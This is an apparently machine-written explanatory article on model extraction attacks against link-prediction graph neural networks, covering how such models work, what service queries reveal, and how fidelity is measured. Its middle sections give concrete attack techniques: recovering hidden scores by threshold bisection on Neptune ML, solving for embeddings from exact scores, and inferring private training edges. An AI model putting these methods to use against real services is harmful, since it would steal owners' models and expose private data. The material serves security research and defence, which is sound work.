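# Model extraction attacks on graph neural networks that predict links

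## How link-prediction GNNs work and what it means to extract a model

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as people and their friendships, customers and the products they bought, or proteins and the proteins they bind to. One of its standard uses is link prediction, in which the model takes two members of the network, called nodes, and predicts whether a connection between them exists or will exist. Many companies sell access to machine-learning models as an online service, where a customer sends an input and gets a prediction back. This exposes the models to extraction attacks, in which someone sends the service many queries, records the answers and trains a copy on them. Most research on extracting GNNs concerns models that sort single nodes into categories, which *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) names as the most common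 target. Link predictors work differently, in ways that affect extraction.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that describe it. For example, four people might form a chain in which A knows B, B knows C, and C knows D. A and B are cyclists with features (1, 0), and C and D are chess players with features (0, 1).

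A GNN represents each node by a vector, its embedding, which it computes by message passing. In every round, the network replaces each node's vector with a combination of that vector and its neighbours' vectors. The simplest combination is a plain average. After one round, A is still at (1, 0) because its only neighbour is another cyclist. B moves to (2/3, 1/3), C moves to (1/3, 2/3), and D stays at (0, 1). A second round moves A to (5/6, 1/6). A's vector now includes some of C's interest in chess, passed through B, although A and C are not neighbours. After *k* rounds, a node's vector combines information from every node within *k* steps of it.

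Real networks learn how to combine. Huang and Lee (2025), in *Demystifying Distributed Training of Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, give the general rule for the vector *h* of node *v* in round *k*:

hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ = UPDATE( hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, AGG( hᵤ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ for all neighbours u of v ) )

Each node's starting vector is its features. AGG combines the neighbours' vectors into one, and UPDATE typically multiplies by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The order of the neighbours does not affect the result, and every node uses the same weights. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) points out that sharing weights lets one trained model run on graphs of any size.

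The best-known variants differ mainly in AGG. A graph convolutional network (GCN) weights each neighbour by a fixed formula that depends on how many neighbours each of the two nodes has. GraphSAGE uses a sample of the neighbours, which reduces computation on large graphs. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

### An encoder and a decoder

Message passing produces a vector for each node, but link prediction requires a score for a pair of nodes. The common solution is to add a decoder, which computes the score from the two nodes' vectors. The GNN that produces the vectors is called the encoder and can be any of those above.

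Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, set the pattern with a two-layer GCN as encoder and embeddings of 16 numbers. Their decoder has no weights of its own. It takes the dot product of the two embeddings (multiply matching entries, then add up) and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ:

score(u, v) = σ( zᵤ · zᵥ )

After two rounds in the chain of four, the dot product is about 0.39 for A and C and about 0.28 for A and D. C and D began with identical features, so the gap comes entirely from the graph, where A and C have a friend in common. Some designers replace the dot product with a small neural network that takes both embeddings and outputs the score.

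Kipf and Welling tested their models on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random true edge above a random non-edge, which is 50% for random guessing. Their plain autoencoder reached 91.0% with node features and 84.3% without them.

A known weakness of this design is that the encoder computes each node's embedding without regard to the other node in the pair. If all four people in the chain had the same features, B and C would get identical embeddings because the chain is symmetric. The decoder would then give A and C, who are strangers, the same score as A and B, who are friends. The effect in practice is less clear, since real nodes mostly start with distinct features or distinct learned vectors, as Ma, Wang and colleagues note in *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction* (2024). They show that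 if those starting vectors are orthogonal and the encoder is linear, one round of message passing followed by a dot product gives a weighted count of common neighbours. With careful tuning, their simple autoencoder beat the strongest of the more elaborate models they compared it with by 6.4% on average.

### SEAL: classifying the surroundings of a pair

*Link Prediction Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang and Chen, 2018) addresses the blind spot with SEAL, a method that takes the subgraph around the two nodes and classifies it as a whole.

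For a pair *x* and *y*, SEAL first collects every node within *h* steps of either one, together with the edges among them. It then labels each node by its distances to the pair. The two targets get a 1, a node one step from both gets a 2, a node one step from one target and two from the other gets a 3, and more distant nodes get higher numbers. SEAL adds these labels to the nodes' other features. A GNN then processes the labelled subgraph, pools all its node vectors into one, and outputs the probability of a link. Without the labels, the network could not tell which two nodes it was scoring. In the chain, B gets a 2 when the pair is A and C, but no node gets a 2 when the pair is A and B, so the network can now distinguish the two cases.

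A small *h* is enough. Zhang and Chen proved that for a broad family of classical link-scoring formulas, the error from ignoring everything beyond *h* steps shrinks at least exponentially as *h* grows, and they used only one or two steps in their experiments. On a network of internet routers, SEAL got an AUC of about 96%, compared with about 62% for Kipf and Welling's variational model and 56% for counting common neighbours, which is barely better than guessing. On a power grid, however, SEAL scored 84%, below the 92% of spectral clustering, a much older technique.

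This approach takes a lot of computation because every pair needs its own subgraph. *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of later methods that avoid this by summarising how far two neighbourhoods overlap and feeding that summary to an ordinary encoder-decoder model. Both designs are therefore in use, and they look the same from outside because each takes a pair of nodes and returns a score.

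### Training on edges and non-edges

Both kinds of model learn from pairs of nodes with known answers. Existing edges are the "yes" examples. A model trained only on these could get every one right by always predicting an edge, so it also needs "no" examples, called negative pairs, which are two nodes without an edge between them. Real graphs have far more non-edges than edges, so developers draw a random sample of non-edges, typically as many as there are edges, according to *Norm Augmented Graph AutoEncoders for Link Prediction* (2025).

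Training then repeats a short loop. The model scores a batch of edges (target 1) and negative pairs (target 0). A loss function, usually binary cross-entropy, penalises low scores on the edges and high scores on the negatives:

loss = −[ average of log(score) over edges + average of log(1 − score) over negative pairs ]

Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the loss. Developers hide some edges before training so they can test the model on them. Kipf and Welling held out 10% of the citation links as a test set and matched them with an equal number of random non-edges.

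The "no" examples are less reliable than the "yes" examples, because a missing edge may be real but unrecorded, which is the kind of edge the model is meant to find. Random negatives are also easy, since two nodes picked at random from a large graph are usually unrelated. *TGSBM* (2026), a paper on a new link predictor, reports results under a stricter protocol called HeaRT, whose negatives resemble real edges, such as pairs of nodes with similar surroundings but no link. Scores fall sharply under HeaRT, and the ranking of models can flip. A high AUC against random pairs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model, or a stolen copy of one, is good.

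Link-prediction models can be transductive or inductive. A transductive model predicts only for nodes in its training graph, while an inductive model also predicts for nodes, or whole graphs, outside that graph. *GRID* (Lou, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a fixed map of protein interactions as a typical transductive case and recommendations for new users as an inductive one. An encoder that starts from a separately learned vector for each node is almost necessarily transductive, because a new node has no such vector. The difference determines what an attacker's query can contain. A query to a transductive model can be as little as two node identifiers, while an inductive service may accept nodes, features and edges that the attacker made up.

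### What counts as extracting a model

The model under attack is called the victim, and the attacker's copy the surrogate. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls them the target model and the substitute model. The attacker usually has black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights, architecture or training data. Fees or rate limits cap the number of queries. The attacker picks inputs, collects the victim's outputs and trains the surrogate to reproduce them. This is much like how the owner trained the victim, except that the victim's outputs replace the correct answers.

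A link predictor can return either a soft label, which is the score itself (say 0.83), or a hard label, which is only the decision "edge" or "no edge". A soft label gives the attacker more information, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become the same hard label, "edge".

*Extraction* here means training a surrogate that mimics the victim's outputs, which *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) calls behavioural cloning. Some attackers also try to recover the weights or the architecture, but recovering the exact weights from outputs alone is often impossible. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain why for a common type of network in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the network's behaviour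 unchanged, so an attacker can't distinguish the two versions with any set of queries.

Jagielski and colleagues also distinguished two aims, accuracy and fidelity, that earlier work tended to conflate. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the true answer. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the victim, whether or not that answer is right. The two are equal if the victim is always right. But if the victim is right on only 90 of 100 test pairs, a surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats all ten mistakes and is 90% accurate, while a surrogate that gets all 100 right has only 90% fidelity.

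Two link predictors can be equally accurate and still disagree on many pairs. If each is right on 90 of 100 pairs, they may make the same ten mistakes, which gives a fidelity of 100%, or each make ten different mistakes, which gives a fidelity of 80%. An experiment that reports only the surrogate's accuracy or AUC therefore doesn't show how closely the surrogate copied the victim. Fidelity on pairs also has a weakness, because edges are so rare that two models can agree on almost every pair by predicting "no edge".

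### Link stealing is a different attack

The vocabulary invites confusion, because "stealing links" sounds like stealing a link predictor.

| | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Link prediction | A graph with some edges missing | Forecasts of the missing or future edges |
| Link stealing | Query access to a GNN, usually a node classifier | Guesses about which edges were in its training graph |
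| Extraction of a link predictor | Query access to a link predictor | A working copy of the model |

*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced link stealing. The attacks target node classifiers, which return a probability for every category for each node. Message passing mixes information between neighbours, so connected nodes tend to get similar probabilities, and an attacker can infer a probable edge from similar outputs. The paper presents eight versions of the attack, one for each combination of three kinds of background knowledge: the nodes' features, part of the graph, and a separate dataset to practise on. On the citation network Citeseer, an attacker with all three reached an AUC of 0.977, and one with only the nodes' features reached 0.878.

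An attack that gives the attacker a list of probable edges but no model is an attack on the privacy of the data. Extraction produces a model, and the attacker need not care which edges the owner trained on. The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* describes GNN extraction as reconstructing the graph's topology along with the node labels. The two attacks are harder to separate for link predictors than for node classifiers, because every output of a link predictor is about an edge.

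### Who would steal one

Jagielski and colleagues sort attackers by motive into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the model's value without paying to develop it. *GENIE* (Bachina, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) presents a watermark for link predictors, a secret behaviour that lets an owner later recognise a copy. It assumes the thief is a rational rival who copies a model through its public interface and then sells predictions in competition with the owner. The obvious commercial setting is recommendation. A shop's "you may also like" feature predicts links between customers and products, using a model trained on purchase records that a newcomer does not have. A copy would give the newcomer some of what the model learned from those records.

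In biology, edges are expensive to obtain because, as He and colleagues point out, it takes laboratory experiments to determine whether two molecules interact. A model trained on thousands of these results captures information that cost a lot to produce. A competitor with a good copy could privately screen candidate pairs and spend its own laboratory budget on the most likely ones. It would want the copy to predict interactions accurately, preferably without the original model's mistakes.

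An attacker doing reconnaissance needs fidelity, because they want a replica on which to rehearse an attack on the original, out of the owner's sight and with no limit on queries. For example, a seller who wants a shop to rank a product higher in its recommendations could try out fake purchases on the replica until one worked. The same purchase would work on the real system only if the replica makes the same mistakes as the original.

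## What a query about a pair asks and what the answer reveals

An attacker can learn only from the queries a service accepts and the answers it returns. A node classifier takes one node and returns a category, whereas a link predictor takes a pair of nodes. This difference changes the number of possible queries, what each query must contain and how much an attacker learns from each answer. Much of this follows from the definitions alone.

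### Two identifiers or a whole graph

In the simplest arrangement, the service holds the graph. A customer sends two identifiers, say paper 17 and paper 2,045, and the service looks up both nodes, runs the model and returns an answer. The threat model of Bachina and colleagues fits this arrangement, with a transductive link predictor behind a public interface. The attacker can only choose the pair, and can't add a node, change a feature or see which neighbours influenced the result.

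In the other arrangement, the customer supplies the graph. A query then consists of the nodes' features, a set of edges and one or more pairs to score, and the model computes new embeddings for that graph, so it must be inductive. Neo4j, a graph database company, offers something close to this. According to its *Training the pipeline*, users can apply a trained link-prediction model to a different graph from the one it learned on, provided the new graph has the same kinds of node properties. An attacker who supplies the graph can invent all of it, as Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2024) do in *Unveiling the Secrets without Data* when they query a victim model with synthetic graphs.

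Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a graph database called Neptune, with a machine-learning feature called Neptune ML. AWS's *Gremlin link prediction queries using link-prediction models in Neptune ML* describes how a user can add new nodes and edges to the stored graph and then request predictions about the new nodes. An attacker with permission to do this could connect an invented node to real nodes of their choice and see how the predictions change.

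### Keeping the answer out of the question

A customer who supplies the graph has to keep the list of context edges, along which the model passes messages, separate from the list of pairs to score. The chain of four friends from the previous section shows why. B is a cyclist, C is a chess player, and they know each other. Suppose someone submits the whole chain and asks whether B and C are linked. Messages pass between the two, their embeddings become (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), and the dot product is 0.44. If the customer deletes the edge between B and C and asks again, B's only neighbour is another cyclist and C's only neighbour is another chess player. Their embeddings stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dot product is 0. The pair and the true answer are the same in both queries, so the 0.44 came entirely from including the edge the customer was asking about.

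*FakeEdge* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes the edge between a queried pair as having a dual role, since it helps determine both the model's input and the correct output. The paper proves that an ordinary GNN cannot learn a representation of a pair's surroundings that ignores whether the edge is present. Counting common neighbours avoids the problem, because an edge between two nodes does not change which neighbours they share. *FakeEdge* proposes either always adding the edge or always removing it, for every pair, in both training and testing. *Neural Common Neighbor with Completion for Link Prediction* (2023) removes it. *SUGER* (2022), a paper on recommending bundles of products, explains that without such a step the model tends to copy the edge from input to output and overfit.

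Software for training GNNs partly separates the edges used for message passing from the pairs to be scored. In *Dataset Splitting*, a tutorial for the popular library PyTorch Geometric, one field holds the edges and another holds the pairs. At test time, the model may pass messages along training and validation edges but not test edges. During training, however, the library's splitting tool lets the same edges serve both roles unless the developer changes a setting, according to PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.transforms.RandomLinkSplit*.

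Each recorded answer depends on both the pair and its context, so the surrogate must be trained with the same context. If the attacker's graph contains the edges being queried, the victim's high scores partly reflect the presence of those edges in the input. A surrogate could match the scores by learning to detect the same edges. It might then agree with the victim almost perfectly on those pairs but be useless on pairs whose edge is missing, which are the pairs the victim was built for.

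### Counting the questions

A graph with *n* nodes has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Cora, the citation network that Kipf and Welling used, has 2,708 papers and therefore 3,665,278 pairs. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Li, Shomer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 5,278 of these are edges, or about one pair in 694.

A service that holds the Cora graph and classifies its papers can answer only 2,708 different queries, one for each paper. The same number of queries to a link predictor covers 0.07% of the possible pairs. The gap widens as graphs grow, because the number of pairs increases with the square of the number of nodes. The collaboration network ogbl-collab has 235,868 nodes and about 27.8 billion pairs. *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (Mattos, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 0.0046% of those pairs are edges.

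A query count is hard to interpret without knowing whether each query covers a pair, a node or a graph. A request that names two nodes returns one answer, while a request that contains a graph of 100 nodes could return answers for all 4,950 of its pairs. In an example from Neo4j's *Applying a trained model for prediction*, a single call covers a graph of eight people and scores the 16 of its 28 pairs that aren't already linked. Two experiments with 1,000 queries each may therefore yield very different amounts of information.

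Random pairs make poor queries. A thousand random pairs from the Cora citation graph contain one or two edges on average, so the attacker would mostly learn that two papers are not linked, which they could have assumed without querying. Pairs with common neighbours or similar features are more informative, but choosing them takes some knowledge of the graph.

### Scores, labels and lists

A service can return a score or a yes/no label for a pair, or a top-*k* list of the *k* most likely partners for one node.

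A label reveals little, partly because most labels are predictable in advance. If the victim model classified every pair correctly, a yes/no answer about a random Cora pair would carry about 0.016 bits of information on average, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question with two equally likely answers. An ordered list of the top five partners for one paper can carry up to 57 bits, because it ranks five of 2,707 candidates. The list also implies thousands of comparisons, since each listed paper must have scored at least as high as the 2,702 unlisted ones. But it does not show whether the best partner scored 0.9 or 0.2, and a service that always returns five names will do so even for a paper with no likely partner. An exact score shows how likely the model considers one link, but gives no direct information about other pairs.

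Real products mix these formats. Neptune ML's documented link-prediction queries start from one node and a type of edge, such as a user and "rated", and return likely partners. According to the AWS manual, "Edge prediction is not yet supported," so a customer cannot submit two nodes and ask whether they are linked. In Gremlin, one of Neptune's query languages, a query returns one result by default and at most 100 per node, according to AWS's *Neptune ML predicates used in Gremlin inference queries*. That page describes an option to fetch confidence scores only for node and edge classification, so a link-prediction query in Gremlin appears to return names alone. In SPARQL, another of Neptune's query languages, link-prediction queries can also return scores. The query in AWS's *SPARQL object prediction example* requests up to five films a person might like, with a score for each.

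Neo4j's procedure reveals more, returning both nodes and a probability. The probabilities in its example have 15 decimal places. The procedure can check every unlinked pair or, on large graphs, run a faster approximate search.

Companies use these tools to build their own predictors. An outsider sees only what the company's website or interface passes on, which may be much less. But Neptune's Gremlin queries accept a threshold and discard every result that scores below it, so an attacker who can set that threshold can recover a hidden score by bisection. If a film appears at a threshold of 0.5 but disappears at 0.75, its score lies between the two, and each further query halves the range. Ten queries locate the score to within about 0.001, provided the film is on the list to begin with.

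A cruder attack is to copy the ranked lists and serve them without training a model. On a graph of 2,708 nodes, one request per node for its top 100 partners would collect nearly everything a recommendation page could display. But the lists would not help with a new customer or product, and they would go out of date as the graph changed. Research on recommender systems has explored training a surrogate model on ranked lists, which can avoid these problems.

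Some services sometimes return different predictions when a query is repeated. Neptune's inductive queries can do this because, by default, they use a random sample of each node's neighbours. AWS offers a setting intended to make the predictions repeatable but does not guarantee that they will be. If a victim's repeated predictions match on only 97% of pairs, and a surrogate also matches the victim on 97%, the remaining disagreement may come from the victim's randomness rather than from errors in the surrogate.

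### Private edges in the answers

The answers can also expose the victim's training data. Training pushes the scores of known edges towards 1. If the service also leaves a known edge in its stored graph when computing embeddings, messages along that edge make the two nodes' embeddings more similar, as happened with B and C. Someone who asks whether two named people are linked may therefore get a high score because a private record links them.

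Stealing a link from a link predictor is very close to making an ordinary query, because the model already compares the two nodes and returns the result. Stealing one from a node classifier takes more work, because the attacker has to compare the model's outputs for the two nodes. In another attack that Lou and colleagues describe, the attacker changes the features of one node and checks whether the output for the other changes.

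A high score alone does not show that an edge was in the training data, because a good predictor also gives high scores to pairs that probably should have an edge but have none recorded. The amount leaked about the training edges depends on how much higher they score than equally plausible pairs that were not in the data.

Refusing to answer queries about known edges doesn't necessarily hide them. Neo4j's procedure leaves out pairs that are already linked. In its example with eight people, anyone who requested every scored pair would get 16 of the 28 possible pairs and could conclude that the missing 12 are the existing relationships. This is harmless when the person asking owns the graph, as is usual, but an operator who opened the procedure to outsiders would let them infer the existing links in the same way.

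When the attacker supplies the graph, the input contains no private edges, so any leak must come through the model's weights. Experiments in this setting can easily give the model too much information. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that earlier work gave the model full information about a node's neighbours, including the link the attacker was trying to infer.

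### Solving for the embeddings

With Kipf and Welling's dot-product decoder, an attacker who sees exact scores can calculate the embeddings without training anything. The attacker reverses the decoder's logistic function to get the original dot product, called the logit:

logit = log( score / (1 − score) )

A score of about 0.881 gives a logit of 2, and a score of about 0.269 gives a logit of −1.

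Suppose each embedding consists of two numbers and the attacker knows the embeddings of two anchor nodes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A third node, with unknown embedding (*x*, *y*), has a logit of *x* with the first anchor and *y* with the second. If the model's answers convert to logits of 2 and −1, the node's embedding is (2, −1). If a fourth node has logits of 1 and 3 with the same anchors, its embedding is (1, 3). The attacker can now predict the model's score for the third and fourth nodes as a pair without querying it. The dot product of their embeddings is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −1, so the score is about 0.269.

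In practice, the attacker does not know where the anchors are, but does not need their exact positions. Rotating every embedding by 90 degrees moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and moves (2, −1) to (1, 2), but the dot products are still 2 and −1. Rotating or reflecting all the embeddings together leaves every score unchanged, so the attacker cannot learn the owner's orientation from queries and can choose any orientation without affecting the predictions.

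This makes it possible to count how much there is to steal. With *n* nodes and *d* numbers per embedding, the model stores *nd* numbers. It takes *d*(*d* − 1)/2 numbers to specify a rotation (one angle in two dimensions, three in three), and these have no effect on the scores. The whole table of scores therefore has

*nd* − *d*(*d* − 1)/2

free numbers, as long as the embeddings make use of all *d* dimensions. For Cora with Kipf and Welling's 16 dimensions, this comes to 43,328 − 120 = 43,208. There are 3,665,278 pairs, but the scores of well-chosen pairs amounting to about 1.2% of them determine all the others.

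An attack can come very close to that number of queries. If the service will score a node against itself, 16 anchors give 136 logits (120 between different anchors and 16 of an anchor with itself), which is enough to place them up to rotation. Each of the other 2,692 nodes then needs 16 queries, for a total of 43,208. Services often exclude self-pairs, as Neo4j does, and the attacker then has to start with more anchors. The smallest group with enough pairs has 23 nodes, which give 253 logits for the 248 free numbers in their embeddings. The total rises only to 43,213, but placing the anchors now takes a numerical search instead of a direct calculation.

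The most obvious obstacle is the limited precision of the scores. Rounding to two decimals does little harm in the example, where 0.88 and 0.27 give logits of 1.99 and −0.99. But logits of 6 and 8 both become a score of 1.00, so the attacker cannot recover either. Errors also grow if the anchors point in nearly the same direction. Extra queries can average out some of the error. Owners can also make the outputs less precise on purpose. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes defences that add noise to the outputs, round them coarsely or return only the top label. Labels and lists give the attacker inequalities instead of equations, so the direct calculation no longer works.

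The decoder matters just as much. Dong and colleagues list the bilinear decoder, which puts a matrix of learned weights between the two embeddings, as a common choice. Its logit is still linear in each embedding when the other is held fixed, so a similar calculation works. A neural network on top of the embeddings breaks this linearity. SEAL breaks it more thoroughly because it labels and processes a new subgraph for every pair. No single vector represents a node in all its pairs, so the attacker has no fixed embedding to solve for. An attacker may still find these victims easy to imitate by training a surrogate, but the algebra no longer guarantees that this will work.

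Even a completely successful attack yields only a table of embeddings for Cora's 2,708 papers, with no rule for computing a new paper's embedding from its features and citations. Adding a newly published paper would take 16 more queries, and the attacker would have to start again if the owner retrained the model. The table amounts to a full theft of a strictly transductive model, which makes predictions only for those nodes, but not of an inductive model, whose encoder also works on other graphs.

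### Degrees of theft

"Stolen" can therefore mean several things, each with its own measurement.

| What the copy reproduces | How to measure it | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Fidelity: the share of pairs with the same yes/no answer | The order and size of the scores |
| Ranking | Overlap between top-*k* lists, or rank correlation over all candidates | The size of the scores, and where "yes" begins |
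| Scores | Average gap between the two models' scores or logits | The embeddings, and answers on other graphs |
| Embeddings | Distance between the two sets of vectors after the best rotation | The encoder that produced them |
| Behaviour on new graphs | Any of the label, ranking or score measures, on graphs that neither model trained on | The weights and architecture |

A copy can match the victim's labels without matching its ranking, or the ranking without the labels. Suppose the victim scores three pairs at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and predicts an edge for any score above 0.5. A copy that scores them at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 ranks them correctly but gets the middle label wrong. A copy that scores them at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 gets every label right but puts the top two pairs in the wrong order. Identical scores guarantee that both labels and ranking match. If the victim and the copy both use dot products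 and have the same embedding dimension, identical scores on all pairs (including self-pairs) also guarantee identical embeddings up to rotation. This doesn't hold for neural decoders, because different embeddings can produce the same scores. Only someone with access to the victim's internals can check the embeddings, which in practice means the owner or a researcher who plays both owner and attacker.

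The table omits accuracy because a model can be as accurate as the victim without resembling it. A rival shop would probably care most about ranking, because customers see the top of a list but not the scores. A rival with plans for another market would need what the bottom row describes.

### The constant answer

Label fidelity is easy to compute, but on pairs it depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. A surrogate that predicts "no edge" for every pair has copied nothing from its target. Yet if the target is a perfect predictor on Cora, the surrogate agrees with it on 3,660,000 pairs, or 99.86% of the total, and disagrees only on the 5,278 edges. On a balanced test, with as many non-edges as edges, it agrees on 50%.

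Real victims predict an edge more often than a perfect one would. Suppose a victim classifies 95% of edges and 95% of non-edges correctly, which looks excellent on a balanced test. Over all node pairs in Cora, it predicts an edge for about 5,000 true edges and 183,000 non-edges, so fewer than 3% of its positive predictions are correct. The constant surrogate, which always predicts "no edge", has a fidelity to this victim of about 94.9% over all pairs. The baseline for a fidelity figure must therefore be calculated from the victim's answers on the test set being used.

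The problem also affects training. Mattos and colleagues analyse the stochastic block model, a standard mathematical model of a graph with communities. Any two nodes in the same community are linked with probability *p*, and any two in different communities with a smaller probability *q*. They prove that if *p* is below one half, the classifier with the highest possible accuracy over all pairs predicts no links, because most pairs are unlinked even inside a community. On a balanced test, by contrast, a classifier that predicts links inside communities can be optimal. An attacker who trained a surrogate only to match a victim's labels on random pairs could run into the same problem and get a model that is nearly always right but useless, because it never predicts a link.

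Tests usually include equal numbers of edges and non-edges, so that a model can't score well by giving every pair the same answer. PyTorch Geometric's splitting tool draws one negative pair per edge by default, and Li and colleagues found the same ratio in the standard evaluation on Cora. The tester must still choose which non-edges to include.

### Easy and hard negative pairs

A worked example by Mattos and colleagues shows how easy random negatives can be. Their graph has ten communities of 1,000 nodes each, with links between 90% of pairs inside a community and 10% of pairs across communities. This leaves 40.5 million non-edges across communities and only 0.5 million inside them. A random sample of non-edges therefore takes fewer than 2% from inside communities, where unlinked pairs look most like linked ones. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of the real graphs they examined,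 where almost none of the random negatives had a common neighbour. The exception was ogbl-ddi, a much denser graph in which most random pairs share neighbours.

Distance adds to the effect. *Evaluating link prediction* (Bhargavi Kalyani I, Mathi and Sett, 2025) points out that new links tend to form between nodes two steps apart, while random pairs are usually farther apart. A model can then do well by telling near pairs from distant ones. The paper tests 58 link-prediction methods on 24 networks, controlling for distance and class balance, and warns that AUC can overestimate performance.

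It helps to translate AUC into ranks. *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026) uses the approximation

AUC ≈ 1 − (average rank of a missing edge) / (number of unlinked pairs)

where the ranking runs over all pairs without a known edge. Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 95% for a GCN on Cora. With about 3.66 million unlinked pairs, that puts the average missing edge at around place 183,000. A few very badly ranked edges can pull this average down, but it shows how a high AUC can coexist with a useless list of recommendations. In the extreme case that Li and colleagues report, ranking pairs by the length of the shortest path between them achieved an AUC above 99% on a large protein network, while not one true edge reached the top 100.

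Measures that emphasize the top of the list are stricter. Hits@*K* is the share of true edges that rank in the top *K* when each is ranked against the negatives. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by each true edge's rank. If three edges rank 1st, 4th and 20th, Hits@10 is 67% and MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3, or 43%.

Li and colleagues also devised HeaRT, the stricter protocol under which *TGSBM* reported its results. For each true edge, HeaRT builds 500 negatives that keep one of the edge's two nodes and replace the other. It picks plausible replacements based on shared neighbours, closeness in the graph and similar features. This resembles a recommender's real task of ranking candidates for one user. On Cora, the GCN's MRR fell from 32.5% with random negatives to 16.6% under HeaRT. Both tests used about 500 negatives per edge, so the drop reflects harder pairs, not a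 longer list. The standard deviation between training runs, averaged over all the models tested on Cora, also fell from 5.2 points to 0.8. Extraction experiments need that stability too, since a spread of five points could hide the difference between a good attack and a mediocre one.

Mattos and colleagues ranked each test edge of Cora against every non-edge in the graph. Four recent GNN models placed only 4% to 7% of the true edges in the top 1,000, and SEAL, in a single run, placed none. A random-walk formula with no learning placed 11%. The four GNN models had AUCs between 93.7% and 96.9% in the tests by Li and colleagues. Ranking against every non-edge takes too much computation for very large graphs, but it shows whether a model can find edges in practice, when nobody has pointed them out.

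The choice of measure doesn't always change the conclusion. *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* found that AUC and two measures that put more weight on the top of the list showed consistent trends across datasets. Comparisons between models may hold under a lenient test even when the absolute scores are misleading.

Fidelity can be distorted in the same way. Suppose a surrogate agrees with its victim on 90% of edges, all easy negatives and 60% of hard negatives. Its fidelity is 94.6% on a balanced test where 2% of the negatives are hard, but 75% if all the negatives are hard. A model trained on similar public data, without querying the victim, would also agree with the victim on nearly all the easy pairs. The surrogate's agreement on hard pairs beyond what such a model achieves is therefore much better evidence of copying than its overall fidelity.

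## Experiments on node classifiers, and why they came first

Most of what researchers know about copying GNNs comes from controlled experiments on node classifiers. The experimenter trains a victim model on a public dataset, plays an attacker with a limited view of the data, and measures fidelity, which is how often the copy and the victim put a node in the same category. In GraphIP-Bench, Zhao and colleagues found that with medium query budgets the strongest attacks exceed 90% fidelity on most of ten node-classification graphs. These figures depend heavily on what the attacker has to begin with. If the victim were a link predictor, some of the usual starting assumptions would give the attacker what the attack is meant to obtain before the first query.

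### The first attacks, 2020 to 2022

DeFazio and Ramesh (2020) introduced the problem in *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*. Their victim was a two-layer GCN that classifies scientific papers by topic. The attacker controlled a small patch of the citation graph, consisting of one paper and every paper within two steps of it. On Cora, these patches averaged 46 papers, or 1.7% of the graph. The victim gives the same answers each time it is queried on an unchanged patch, so the attacker had to alter the patch to learn anything new.

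For each topic, the attacker gives every paper in the patch a new set of words typical of that topic, links all the papers in the patch to each other, and records the victim's answers. The added links are meant to reduce the influence of papers just outside the patch, which the attacker can't see but which still affect the answers. After several rounds for each topic, the attacker trains a GCN on all the recorded versions of the patch.

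With ten rounds for each of Cora's seven topics, the copy agreed with the victim on an average of 77% of papers across ten patches. With 100 rounds per topic, two other patches reached 82% and 83%. One of those two had only 13 papers and had scored 36% with one round per topic. DeFazio and Ramesh call their results preliminary. The attacker has to know in advance how often each word occurs in each topic, and the owner would easily notice someone repeatedly rewriting and linking up a whole neighbourhood. DeFazio and Ramesh were also surprised that the copy was more faithful when it learned from the victim's top category alone than from the full set of probabilities.

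Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, examined how much the attacker needs to know. They considered three kinds of knowledge: the features of some nodes, the connections between nodes, and a shadow graph (a separate graph from the same domain). Each combination of these gives a different attack, for seven in total. The victim is again a two-layer GCN and returns only a category.

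The attacker fills in whatever data is missing. If they know their own nodes' features and connections but not the neighbours' features, they estimate the missing ones from a weighted average of known features nearby. If they don't know any connections, they use an algorithm that proposes edges based on the features. If they don't know any features, they give each node a vector that only identifies it.

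| What the attacker knows | Fidelity on Cora | Fidelity on Citeseer | Fidelity on Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and connections | 89.6% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Features only | 82.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| Connections only | 80.9% | 60.2% | 72.8% |
| Shadow graph only | 79.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| Shadow graph, features and connections | 79.0% | 73.6% | 83.7% |
| Shadow graph and features | 80.7% | 72.7% | 81.8% |
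| Shadow graph and connections | 79.1% | 73.1% | 81.3% |

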